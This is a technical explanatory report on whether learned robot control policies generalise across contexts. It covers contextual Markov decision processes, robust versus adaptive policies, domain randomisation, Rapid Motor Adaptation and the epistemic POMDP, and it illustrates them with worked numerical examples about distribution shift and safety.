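# Can a learned strategy be applied in every context, and what does the answer mean for robot safety?

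## What makes a learned strategy universal?

In robot learning, a machine's behaviour comes from data, whereas older methods relied on a program that an engineer wrote step by step. In reinforcement learning, one of its main branches, a robot or a simulation of it tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results, and an algorithm adjusts the behaviour to raise the total score. In imitation learning, the algorithm copies the recorded actions of an expert. Either way, the learning happens in a limited number of settings, such as a simulator, a laboratory or a few buildings, and the robot then works in others.

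In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a cleaning robot whose strategies for an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They added that harsh materials that work well on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and that a robot that had never encountered a pet might try to wash an office pet with soap. They warned that a system in an unfamiliar setting may perform badly and still be highly confident.

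In the example, a robot could clean both places well by using one set of materials in the office and another in the factory. Whether its strategy applies everywhere therefore depends on whether "strategy" means scrubbing with a particular chemical or the rule for choosing a chemical based on the building.

### Policies and contexts

*Multi-Task Generalization for Robotics* (Xiong, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes robot control as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a robot. At each step the robot is in a state s, for instance the positions and speeds of its joints and nearby objects. It takes an action a, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the robot receives a numerical reward. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return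 is the sum of its rewards, with later ones often counting for less. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. Where the sensors reveal only part of the state, the policy works from observations, usually with some memory of earlier ones.

One Markov decision process describes one robot doing one task in one world. To cover many worlds, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, assigned a separate process to each value of a context c, with the same states and actions in every process. The context is whatever stays fixed during an episode and affects which action is right. Their examples were visitors to a website and patients with diabetes. For machines, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) lists friction, elasticity and mass. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why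 Generalization in RL is Difficult*, express the same idea by splitting the full state into a context c, which is constant through the episode, and a part s, which changes.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a distribution p(c) for how often each context occurs, and leaves open whether the robot can observe c. In its example of a self-driving car, a single context includes the destination, which determines the reward; the road surface, which changes how the car moves; the weather and time of day, which change what its cameras record; and the city, which changes the scenes where its journeys begin. The car observes some of this directly and has to infer the rest.

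Most research on unseen settings still uses this simplified model, according to *Before We Adapt* (2026). Biedenkapp objects in *Contextual Intelligence* that real contexts change during an episode, as when a robot steps off a paved path to let a pedestrian pass and meets new friction, or when its own movements drain its battery. Splitting the episode into shorter pieces handles the change in friction, but it works less well for the battery, because there is no moment when one context ends and the next begins.

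### One behaviour or one policy

Xiong notes that most robots in use today repeat a fixed sequence of actions that a programmer wrote. The actions given by a policy π(a | s) depend on the state s. A policy π(a | s, c) also depends on the context c, so it can give different actions in the same state when the contexts differ.

The claim that a learned strategy suits every context can mean that a fixed behaviour, the same action or routine each time, is right everywhere, or that a universal policy is right everywhere because it conditions on the context c. The claim about fixed behaviour is false if any two contexts require different actions in the same state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a simple example in which an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the bridge is then moved by one cell for the test. Following the old route unchanged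 can now end in the lava.

Biedenkapp reduces the problem to two bits, the context and the action. The reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally common, a policy that does not receive the context averages 0.5 whatever it does, because each action is correct half the time. A policy that outputs the opposite of the context earns 1 every time.

Many practical systems rely on a compromise, a robust policy, which does acceptably across many contexts without identifying which one it is in. A legged robot, for example, might use the same careful gait on every floor. According to Biedenkapp, performance suffers because a policy that has to work on average is often second-best in any particular environment, and one that engineers optimise for the worst case becomes very conservative. The two-bit problem allows no such compromise.

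As for the claim about universal policies, the existence of one is almost trivial. Suppose engineers have K contexts and a specialist policy for each, π₁ to π_K. They can define

π(a | s, c) = π_c(a | s),

which amounts to looking up the context and then doing what the specialist for it would do. This is a single policy, since it is one function from state and context to action, and in every context it earns exactly what the specialist earns. If each specialist is the best possible for its context, then the combined policy also has the best possible average, however common or rare each context may be. Hallak and colleagues remark that when the contexts are observable and finite in number one can simply learn K models. *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022), which applies the same framework to tuning software while it runs, observes that with a visible context the whole problem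 is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process.

The construction is correct, but it assumes that the list is complete, that the value of c is correct at the moment of action, and that the entry for that value is good. These assumptions cover nearly everything that is difficult in practice.

### What the construction takes for granted

A lookup table covers only the contexts someone put in it. Friction and mass vary continuously, so no finite table can list every value, and a learning algorithm has to work out what to do in unlisted contexts from the examples it has. In Procgen, a benchmark of video games with computer-generated levels, the usual test is to train on 200 levels and then measure performance over the full range. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee of success from the contextual model alone, because it is easy to design families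 of contexts in which the training examples contain no usable information about the rest. A proof also needs an assumption about how the contexts resemble one another.

Even when environments are very similar, a strategy that works across them can be hard to find. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) constructed a family of environments that respond identically to every action and whose rewards differ at each step only by an amount on the order of 1/H, where H is the number of steps in the task. A known algorithm solves any one of these environments efficiently, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Yet with |A| actions and d features describing each state and action, any algorithm needs on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return, on a scale from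 0 to 1, is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's.

The environments in the proof are branching trees, and small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared path among all the others. With two actions at each of thirty steps, there are about a billion paths. The proof shows that training can fail to find a policy that works everywhere even when one exists, but it uses a worst case built to be hard and does not show that warehouses or kitchens are like that. Malik and colleagues also found that the training needed grows only polynomially if the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, including those off the best path. They proved this only for environments with identical, deterministic transitions, which they call a toy setting.

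Perception also matters, because an agent that cannot observe its context directly has to identify it. Hallak and colleagues point out that every new episode brings some loss until the agent has done so, and its total shortfall against an agent that knows the context from the start therefore keeps growing with the number of episodes. If an episode is too short for identification, they suggest optimising for the worst case over all the contexts. Policies that estimate their context from experience try to shorten the period of loss before identification.

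A robot that has the correct value of c must also respond to it correctly. Biedenkapp describes a delivery robot that should put safety first when it approaches a person but can approach another machine differently. He also describes a self-driving car that leaves a German motorway without a general speed limit and enters a country that has one. A car with satellite positioning can easily detect the border. Whether it then slows down depends on what it learned in training to do when c is "abroad". If training never included that value, the car's response is whatever the network happens to compute.

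### A cart at a blind corner

To illustrate these conditions with numbers, suppose a warehouse cart comes to a blind corner. Full speed earns +1 if the way is clear and −100 if a person is there. Slowing down, which we assume is safe, earns 0 in both cases. Each pass is one episode, and the context is whether someone is standing round the corner. Following the definition in Kirk and colleagues, a policy's value is the average of its expected returns across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

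When a person is present in 1% of passes, a cart that always goes fast averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and a cart that always slows averages 0. A cart that recognises people perfectly, going fast when the way is clear and slowing otherwise, averages 0.99. If the recogniser is wrong 5% of the time in each case, the cart gets +1 in 95% of the clear passes and meets a person at full speed in 5% of the others, so it averages 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 100, or about 0.89. The company then moves the same cart to a busier building, where people are present in 20% of passes.

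| What the cart does | Average, person in 1% of passes | Average, person in 20% of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always full speed | −0.01 | −19.20 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect recognition | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Recognition wrong 5% of the time | 0.89 | −0.24 |

The cart with the fallible recogniser was nearly the best option, but is now worse than crawling round every corner. Its software and error rate have not changed. It now meets a person at full speed once in 100 passes, up from once in 2,000. Few warehouse operators would accept even the earlier rate, which a positive average had hidden.

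The change between the two buildings is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) represents this as two distributions over contexts, one for training and one for evaluation. For the cart, the probability of a person rises from 0.01 in training to 0.20 in evaluation. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting fall in average return, here 1.13, the generalisation gap. They caution against relying on it alone. The always-slow cart, for example, has a gap of zero but earns no reward in either building.

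Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define a shift more broadly. Their definition requires a change in at least one of five things that generate the robot's experience: the starting situation, how sensors turn a situation into observations, how hardware and software execute the policy, how the world responds to actions, and how rewards arise. Updates to the policy through learning do not count. The busier building changes the starting situation. Dust on the cart's lens would change the observations, running a compressed version of its network on a cheaper chip could change the execution, and a polished floor would change how the world responds by lengthening the cart's braking distance. They argue that success under one of these changes does not establish success under another. None of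 the studies they selected had tested a change in observation or execution.

An imperfect recogniser and the new mix of contexts are both needed to make the cart harmful. If p is the share of passes with a person and e is the error rate, the average reward per pass is (1 − p)(1 − e) − 100pe. When e is zero, this is 1 − p, which is never negative, so a cart that always recognised its context would lose reward in a busy building only because fewer corners are clear. When e is 5%, the average falls below zero once p exceeds about 16%. In the busier building, the cart would do better than slowing every time only if its error rate fell below about 3.8%.

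Full speed is worthwhile only if the chance of a person being present is below 1 in 101. When the recogniser outputs "clear", that chance is about 0.05% in the quiet building and 1.3% in the busy one, so after the same output the cart should go at full speed in the quiet building and slow down in the busy one. The context also includes how busy the building is, which stays fixed for much longer than a single pass, but the cart's policy does not have this as an input. A running count of the recogniser's outputs would give a clue, since it outputs "person" in about 6% of passes in the quiet building and 23% in the busy one.

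An agent cannot detect some shifts from its starting observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera records "left" in 70% of starts both before and after the change, so the agent can detect the mismatch only once it moves.

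## How can one policy adapt its behaviour to its context?

*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) replaces the lookup table of specialist policies with two neural networks. Its context, μ, is a list of physical quantities, such as the mass of a block or the friction of a floor. One network is the universal policy π(x, μ), where x is the robot's state. The other, φ, estimates μ from the last few states and actions. Engineers call this system identification, and here it is "online" because it runs while the robot moves. At every time step, φ estimates μ, π uses the estimate to choose an action, and the action and resulting state are added to the history that φ uses for its next estimate.

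### Training the policy and the estimator

They first tried something close to the lookup table, training separate policies for different values of μ and fitting one function through them. It generalised poorly, because in many fast-moving tasks a small change in μ requires a drastically different policy. Training a single large network directly worked better. For each run, the simulator draws a random value of μ from a chosen range, uses it in the robot's physics and gives it to the policy as an input. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on experience pooled across runs. Learning to balance a double pendulum on a cart took 500 updates of 150,000 simulated steps each, or 75 million steps in total.

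The estimator φ is trained second, by ordinary supervised learning. The simulator has the true μ for every stretch of movement, so φ is trained to minimise the squared difference between its estimates and the true values. At first the combined system performed much worse than the same policy with the true μ, because all the training examples came from runs in which the policy had the correct context, and these contained only good movements. In use, when φ made an error, the policy acted on it and the robot moved in ways absent from the training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore collected more runs in which the policy acted on φ's estimates while the physics followed the true values, and they retrained φ on the old and new examples together. After three to five rounds of this, the combined system performed nearly as well as the policy with the true μ.

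They tested it on four simulated tasks. A pendulum's centre of mass varied, an arm had to throw a block of unknown mass to a height of two metres and no further, a one-legged hopper crossed floors of unknown friction, and a cart swung up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip. Three time steps of history were enough for φ. But knowing the context did not make every context manageable. Even when given the true friction coefficient, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, the hopper performed well only from about 0.6 upwards.

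The hopper also ran on a track where friction was 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres. The full system did about as well on this track as the policy given the true friction, and sometimes better, although neither network had trained on friction that changed during a run. A copy of the policy whose friction input stayed at 0.9 did worse.

In the cart and pole task, the pole was 0.2 to 0.8 metres long and the weight 0.1 to 1.0 kg during training, but a further test used lengths of 0.8 to 1.4 metres and weights of 1.0 to 1.9 kg. Surprisingly, the policy did clearly better in this test with φ's estimates than with the true values. Yu and colleagues suggest that φ varies its estimates from moment to moment and in effect switches between behaviours that the policy has already learned. It may also matter that a network trained only on lengths up to 0.8 metres responds almost arbitrarily to a length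 of 1.4 metres. All these experiments used one simulator, with at most four unknown quantities and no real robot.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation also trains one policy over many simulated contexts, but the policy does not receive μ. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return averaged over random draws of μ, and its designers hope the real world will resemble one of the draws. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, calls the method static if the distribution of draws stays the same throughout training and adaptive if it changes during learning. The adaptive version requires data from the target robot. In adversarial versions, random disturbances or a second learner make the simulated robot's task harder.

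Whether training under varied conditions produces a robust policy or an adaptive one depends largely on whether the policy has memory. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. They randomised 95 quantities, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions, then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. A network with no memory, trained without randomisation, failed in all 10 trials. With randomisation, the memoryless network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. With so few trials, chance may account for part of the difference. The memory can summarise how the puck and arm have responded so far, which lets the policy adjust to them without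 explicitly estimating friction or mass.

Peng and colleagues preferred this design to a separate estimator because an estimator requires someone to decide in advance which quantities matter. Their results show how hard that is to guess. In training, keeping the mass of the arm's parts fixed cut success on the real arm from 89% to 64%, fixing the delay between actions cut it to 29%, and leaving out sensor noise cut it to 25%. The policy with memory also succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the underside of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

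### The price of caution

Suppose a robot can walk safely at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor and at 0.5 on a wet one, and cannot tell the two apart. Training for the best average weighs the distance gained on dry floors against the falls on wet ones. Training for the worst case instead looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over c of J(π, c),

where J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c. Only the context with the lowest return counts. At 1.5 metres per second the robot falls on wet floors, so the solution is to walk at 0.5 on every floor, however rare the wet ones are. A floor sensor would remove the need for this caution, but the objective gives no reason to use it. Extra speed on dry floors leaves the minimum unchanged as long as the wet floor is still the worst case.

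An adaptive robot could walk slowly for one second, estimate the friction, and speed up if the floor seems dry. On a 20-second walk, it gains 19 metres over the cautious robot whenever it correctly identifies a dry floor. If 10% of floors are wet and the estimate is wrong 5% of the time, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.95 × 19, or about 16 metres. In 0.5% of walks, the robot speeds up on a wet floor and, we assume, falls. Adapting is then worthwhile unless a fall is at least as bad as losing about 3.2 kilometres of walking. On a two-second walk, the average gain is under a metre, and the threshold drops to about 170 metres. Adapting is therefore worthwhile when the context lasts much longer than the time needed to identify it and mistakes do little harm. A robot that carries a patient meets neither condition if each corridor has a different floor, because the floor changes too often and a fall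 could injure the patient.

Roboticists have found the same trade-off in practice. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), too much variation in the simulated physics can reduce precision or make training needlessly hard. It recommends measuring the machine's important properties as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain.

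Engineers can also let the policy keep learning after deployment. They usually freeze it, because further reinforcement learning is unstable and involves trying actions that may be unsafe on the real machine. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines randomised pretraining with a form of learning designed to limit unsafe actions. In its experiments, the policy adapted to the real robot's physics without losing the general behaviour it had learned in simulation. This allows a closer fit to the robot than fixed weights do, but the robot then runs a policy that differs from the one engineers tested before deployment.

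### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied the combination of universal policy and estimator to a real robot, the A1, which has four legs and weighs about 12 kg. A legged robot that walks badly on a new surface may break before it has collected even a few minutes of data, so the researchers trained everything in simulation and aimed for adaptation within a fraction of a second.

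In the first phase of training, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the context, including the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's state and previous action. The encoder and the policy train together to maximise return, so the eight numbers need only describe how the robot should change its behaviour. In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. It can do this because factors like friction and load affect how the robot's actual movement differs from the movement the policy commands. As in earlier work by Yu and colleagues, the module trains on movements that result from its own imperfect estimates. On the robot, it updates its estimate 10 times a second,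 while the policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared six controllers in simulation. The physical parameters changed at random about once a second, over ranges slightly wider than those used in training.

| Controller | Information about the context | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | None | 62.4% |
| RMA's policy without the adaptation module | No estimate from recent movement | 52.1% |
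| Explicit system identification | Estimates of the physical quantities | 56.5% |
| Optimisation on data from the new setting | Eight numbers, fitted to 40,000 samples | 41.7% |
| RMA | Eight numbers, estimated from half a second | 73.5% |
| Expert | The true eight numbers | 76.2% |

RMA made up about 80% of the difference between the robust policy and the expert, which itself failed in almost a quarter of episodes. Explicit estimation did worse than no estimation. One likely reason is that different physical causes can have the same effect on the robot's movement, and explicit estimation has to tell them apart from the robot's history, while RMA's eight numbers only need to capture the effect. Without its adaptation module, RMA's policy also did worse than the robust policy, so a policy that relies on its context can be a worse choice than a robust one if the estimate is missing.

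The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It crossed an oily patch with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs and descended steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. Its training had included no stairs or sinking ground. It carried loads of up to 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg. When the researchers switched off the adaptation module, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. Each indoor test had only about five trials. The researchers did not run the robust policy on the real robot because they wanted to avoid damaging it, so the comparison between robust and adaptive control comes only from simulation.

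### Language, images and memory

A walking policy has one task, whereas a generalist robot policy has to infer its task from its inputs. The common design is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short series of movements. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) describes such a model as a universal policy in a contextual Markov decision process. The context is the task, which in practice means a particular instruction in a particular environment. The instruction supplies part of the context directly, and the model has to infer the rest from the images, such as the layout of a kitchen and the shape of an object.

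The researchers started from π0.5, an existing model of this kind, which picked up household objects in simulated homes in about 30% of attempts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on between 1 and 144 tasks, each of which paired an object with a scene. One method trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. Two others trained a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out. One of these used the critic to choose the best of 32 actions that the unchanged policy proposed, and the other used it to guide changes to the policy.

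Training on one task lowered performance on unseen objects below that of the original model. With more tasks, the methods that used a critic raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and up to 39 points on unseen objects. Training on many objects improved results on both new objects and new scenes, while training on 16 scenes with a single object hardly helped with new objects. On wine bottles, both methods that changed the policy did much worse than the original, but choosing among the unchanged policy's proposals raised success to about 44%. On LIBERO, a second benchmark with more varied tasks, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no comparable improvement on unseen tasks. All of these results come from simulation, which omits many of the ways such policies fail on real robots.

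In their formal model, the policy acts on the current state and the task, with no record of earlier steps. A camera image can show that an object is a bottle, but if the bottle is opaque, the image may not show whether it is full. To find out, the robot has to lift the bottle and remember what happened.

Tutum, AbdulQuddos and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context*, tested such a memory in two small video games and a driving simulator. One network reacts to the current situation, a second accumulates a memory of how actions have turned out, and a third combines their outputs into an action. They varied one physical parameter at a time by 10 to 20% in training, depending on the game, and all of them at once by 35 to 75% in the tests. In both games, the full system generalised much better than versions with only the reactive network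 or only the memory. In driving it made better progress than both, but it was only about as safe as the memory-only version, measured by lane position and steadiness of steering.

In one game, the agent had to fly through gaps between pipes. Tutum and colleagues examined a setting with unusually strong forward thrust and unusually weak gravity. The version without memory hit five pipes, and the version with memory alone hit six. The full system passed all 21 and never used the upward flap, which would have pushed it too high.

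### When a policy needs its context

How much a policy loses without context or memory depends on whether different contexts require conflicting actions. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple problem in which an agent must reach a goal whose location is the context. A reward that arrives t steps later is worth γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1.

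Suppose there are N goals at least d steps apart and the agent starts in the middle. An agent that knows the context goes straight to the right goal. One that does not has to visit them in turn, and the ratio of its average value to the informed agent's is at most

(1/N) × (1 − γᴺᵈ)/(1 − γᵈ).

With four goals 100 steps apart and γ = 0.99, the ratio is at most 39%, and it approaches 1/N, or 25%, as the goals move further apart. If all the goals overlap, the uninformed agent can head for the area they share. It then achieves at least γ^τ of the informed agent's value, where τ is the number of steps needed to cross a goal's radius. For τ = 5, this lower bound is 95%, however many goals there are. The proof covers deterministic policies in an idealised space. Beukman and colleagues show that it also applies to some changes in physics, such as when the context rotates the direction in which each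 action moves the agent.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. In one simulated system, the context multiplies the effect of the agent's action. When the multiplier was always positive, a policy that did not receive it did only slightly worse than policies that did. When the multiplier could also be negative, the same action had opposite effects in different contexts, and the policy that did not receive the multiplier failed completely. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy that did not receive the pole's length eventually performed about as well as the others, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach a score that they reached in under 100,000.

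Adding context can make a policy perform worse. Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the context, each set to 1 in training and 0 in testing. The usual design, which appends the context to the state, performed much worse with 20 of these numbers. A design that uses the context to generate the weights of a small additional network inside the policy stayed fairly stable even with 100. Incorrect and noisy context still made this second design perform worse. Most of the experiments also gave the policy the true context, which a robot outside a simulator rarely has.

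### What adaptation depends on

All these methods assume that the new context lies within or close to the range covered in training. Kumar and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and Korniak and colleagues consider generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic. Yet the A1 walked down stairs it had never trained on, and the agent in the flying game coped with physics well outside its training limits. A plausible explanation is that the new situations called for responses the policies had already learned. A foot that sinks into sand, for example, may need much the same correction as one that lands on uneven ground. If so, what matters is whether the policy has learned the responses that a new context requires. Engineers can find this out by testing, but not from a list of the frictions and masses used in training.

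The methods also assume that the robot can infer the context before any harm is done. On the oily patch, the A1's estimate changed only after its feet had begun to slip. That was early enough for it to recover in most runs, but it sometimes fell after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks caught several of its legs. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in the half-second of history that RMA uses. Moving more slowly gives the estimator more time, but a robot that stands still gets almost no information about friction.

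A robot cannot always detect its context from its own movement in time. It may discover that a glass is fragile only when the glass breaks, and a person behind a blind corner does not affect a cart's wheels at all. Cameras can reveal some contexts earlier, which is why Kumar and colleagues name vision as the next step for a robot that had so far walked without it. Until the robot has enough evidence, it must act without knowing its context, either by weighing the possibilities or by handing control to a policy trained only to keep it out of unsafe states.

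## Why can the best strategy in training be the wrong one elsewhere?

A policy can fail in a new setting even when the setting comes from the same population as the training settings and the robot's sensors miss nothing. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters to feed them. It trains in a few zoos and then works in new ones. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows unambiguously where the otters are.

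In the training zoos, following the map is the best strategy. A network can learn to read a small number of maps perfectly, so following the map succeeds every time, and an algorithm that maximises return will settle on it. The map of a new zoo is just as clear, but the network has never processed it. If the network reads 90% of new maps correctly, the robot finds the otters less often than it would have by looking through the windows. No one could tell this from the training results, because looking through the windows was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

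Training in more zoos makes the network better at reading new maps, and above 95% accuracy, using the map becomes the right choice in new zoos too. The best strategy for the same unfamiliar zoo therefore depends on how many zoos the robot trained in.

### Environments that fit the training data

Ghosh and colleagues trace the failure to a form of hidden information. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent observes only part of the state. The zookeeper's task is effectively a POMDP even though the map gives the otters' location in full, because many rules for reading maps agree on the few training maps but disagree on a new one. Each rule corresponds to a different possible environment, and the agent cannot tell from the training data which one is real.

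The formal version begins with a prior P(M), which assigns a probability to each environment M that might be the true one. Training supplies evidence D, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M | D), the probability of each environment given D. Each M describes every zoo, so two candidates can agree about the training zoos and differ about all the others. In the *epistemic POMDP* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), each episode starts by randomly drawing one environment M from the posterior. The agent acts in M until the episode ends. It observes the state of M as usual, but not which M it is in.

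Proposition 5.1 in their paper states that

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

where J_po(π) is the expected return of policy π in the epistemic POMDP and J_M(π) is its expected return in environment M. The right-hand side is the return to expect from π after training, averaged over the environments that the evidence leaves open. So the policy that does best in this artificial problem also has the highest expected return of any policy in the real, unknown environment. The proof takes a few lines, because both sides turn out to be the same average over the posterior.

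In each candidate environment, some policy reads every map perfectly, but the robot has to choose one way to read the maps without knowing which candidate is real. If its reading of a new map is right in candidates whose probabilities add up to 90%, following the map is worth 0.90, which is less than the 0.95 it would get by looking through the windows.

The proposition assumes a well-specified prior, meaning that the true environment is a draw from P(M). If the designers' prior left out zoos with frosted windows, the calculated value of the windows would still be 0.95 in a zoo where looking through them never works. The proposition also concerns an average, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability, as it did for the warehouse cart.

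### Guessing again after a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image recognition. The agent sees a small picture of a clothing item and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent sees the same picture and guesses again, up to 20 guesses in total.

An agent trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to choose one label for each picture and repeat it. This is optimal on the training pictures, where the first guess is right. On a new picture, if the first guess was wrong, the agent kept repeating it. Two simple variants matched the agent's training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

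If there is no 20-guess limit and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, repeating a wrong label forever gives a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The penalty for elimination is highest when the correct label comes last, after nine wrong guesses, and is then (1 − 0.9⁹)/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.1. If the second guess is right, the penalty for elimination is only 1.

Elimination requires memory, because the picture stays the same and only the record of earlier guesses changes. Suppose that two labels are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and that later mistakes count as much as early ones. Elimination makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, always choosing the likelier label means guessing wrong forever in 20% of episodes. The best policy without memory chooses randomly, giving each label a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood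 (here two thirds and one third), and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

An agent can use its first failures to work out which environment it is in, much as a robot can estimate friction from its own slips, although in the agent's case no physical quantity is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks with memory generalise well, including the one Peng and colleagues used to push a puck.

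### How far a standard policy can fall short

If one policy is the best in every environment that is possible under the posterior, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. But a policy that is best in nearly all of them can do worse on average than one that acts at random. Ghosh and colleagues show this with two environments and two actions. Staying always gives a reward of 0. Switching gives 1 in the first environment, which has probability 1 − ε, and −c in the second, which has probability ε. A policy that always switches is optimal with probability 1 − ε, but whenever c is greater than 1/ε − 1, its expected return is lower than that of a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the two actions.

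The numbers were nearly the same for the warehouse cart at the blind corner. In the quiet building, always going fast was right in 99% of passes but averaged −0.01. Tossing a coin at each corner would have done better, averaging −0.005. Since c can be arbitrarily large, a policy that is almost certainly optimal can do arbitrarily badly.

A second example concerns the lookup table of specialist policies from the beginning of this report. Two environments are equally likely, and the agent has three actions. The first earns 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, the second earns −2 in A and 1 in B, and staying earns 0 in both. A specialist for A would always take the first action, and a specialist for B the second. If the agent cannot tell A from B, each of these actions earns −0.5 on average, so the best policy without memory is to stay, even though staying is the wrong choice in both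 environments. A method that combines the specialists' actions would never produce this policy, because neither specialist ever stays.

The restriction to policies without memory matters because an agent that could try the first action once and remember the reward would lose 0.5 on average on that try and could then earn 1 at every later step. A robot has this option only if the −2 stands for something it can recover from.

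Many training methods already add some randomness to a policy. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the resulting policy can also fall arbitrarily far short of the best one, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent has yet to learn, and a general-purpose setting doesn't account for that. An agent should act decisively in a maze like those in its training, but in one where it is much less certain of the way out, some random exploration may be better than repeating a confident mistake.

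### The Procgen experiments

For images, nobody can calculate the exact posterior over environments, so Ghosh and colleagues built a rough approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws four overlapping samples of the training levels, trains a separate policy on each, and penalizes each policy for straying far from a combined policy. To form the combined policy, it takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales the results to add up to one. The combined policy therefore puts most of its probability on one action when the four policies strongly favor the same one, and spreads it over several when they disagree.

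They compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on four Procgen games where earlier work had found generalisation hard. Both methods trained on the usual 200 levels of each game. Over five training runs per game, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish, LEEP matched PPO and its scores varied less between runs.

When PPO trained on only 50 levels of Maze, its score on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Training four policies without the penalty also improved on PPO in Maze, but by less, so LEEP's improvement did not come only from using several policies.

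These experiments are better evidence for the diagnosis than for a remedy that would work on robots. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only very crudely represent all the possibilities the training data leave open, and they chose games with a known generalisation problem. A wrong turn in a computer-generated maze also does little harm.

### A cue that stops working

Training in more zoos would eventually fix the zookeeper's problem, but other failures persist however much data of the same kind a robot collects. Suppose a delivery robot crosses corridors where a device with a flashing light is sometimes active. The light is flashing and the floor is wet in 19% of corridors, flashing and dry in 1%, off and wet in 1%, and off and dry in 79%. Driving fast earns +1 on a dry floor and −10 on a wet one, and driving slowly earns 0. The best policy is to drive slowly when the light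 is flashing and fast when it is off, since only one floor in 80 is wet when the light is off. This policy earns an average of 0.69 per corridor.

The robot then moves to a building where the manager has switched off all the devices. Whether its policy still works depends on what the devices are. If they are floor washers, they cause the wet floors, so switching them off leaves few wet floors. If they are leak detectors, the wet floors cause the flashing, so switching the detectors off leaves the floors as wet as before.

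| After the devices are switched off | Floor washers | Leak detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of floors that are wet | 1.25% | 20% |
| Average for driving fast | 0.86 | −1.20 |
| Average for driving slowly | 0 | 0 |

The figures from the first building are identical in both cases, so the robot could not learn which way the causation runs, however many more corridors it saw there. It needs a case where someone switched a device on or off, or some other knowledge of how the devices work.

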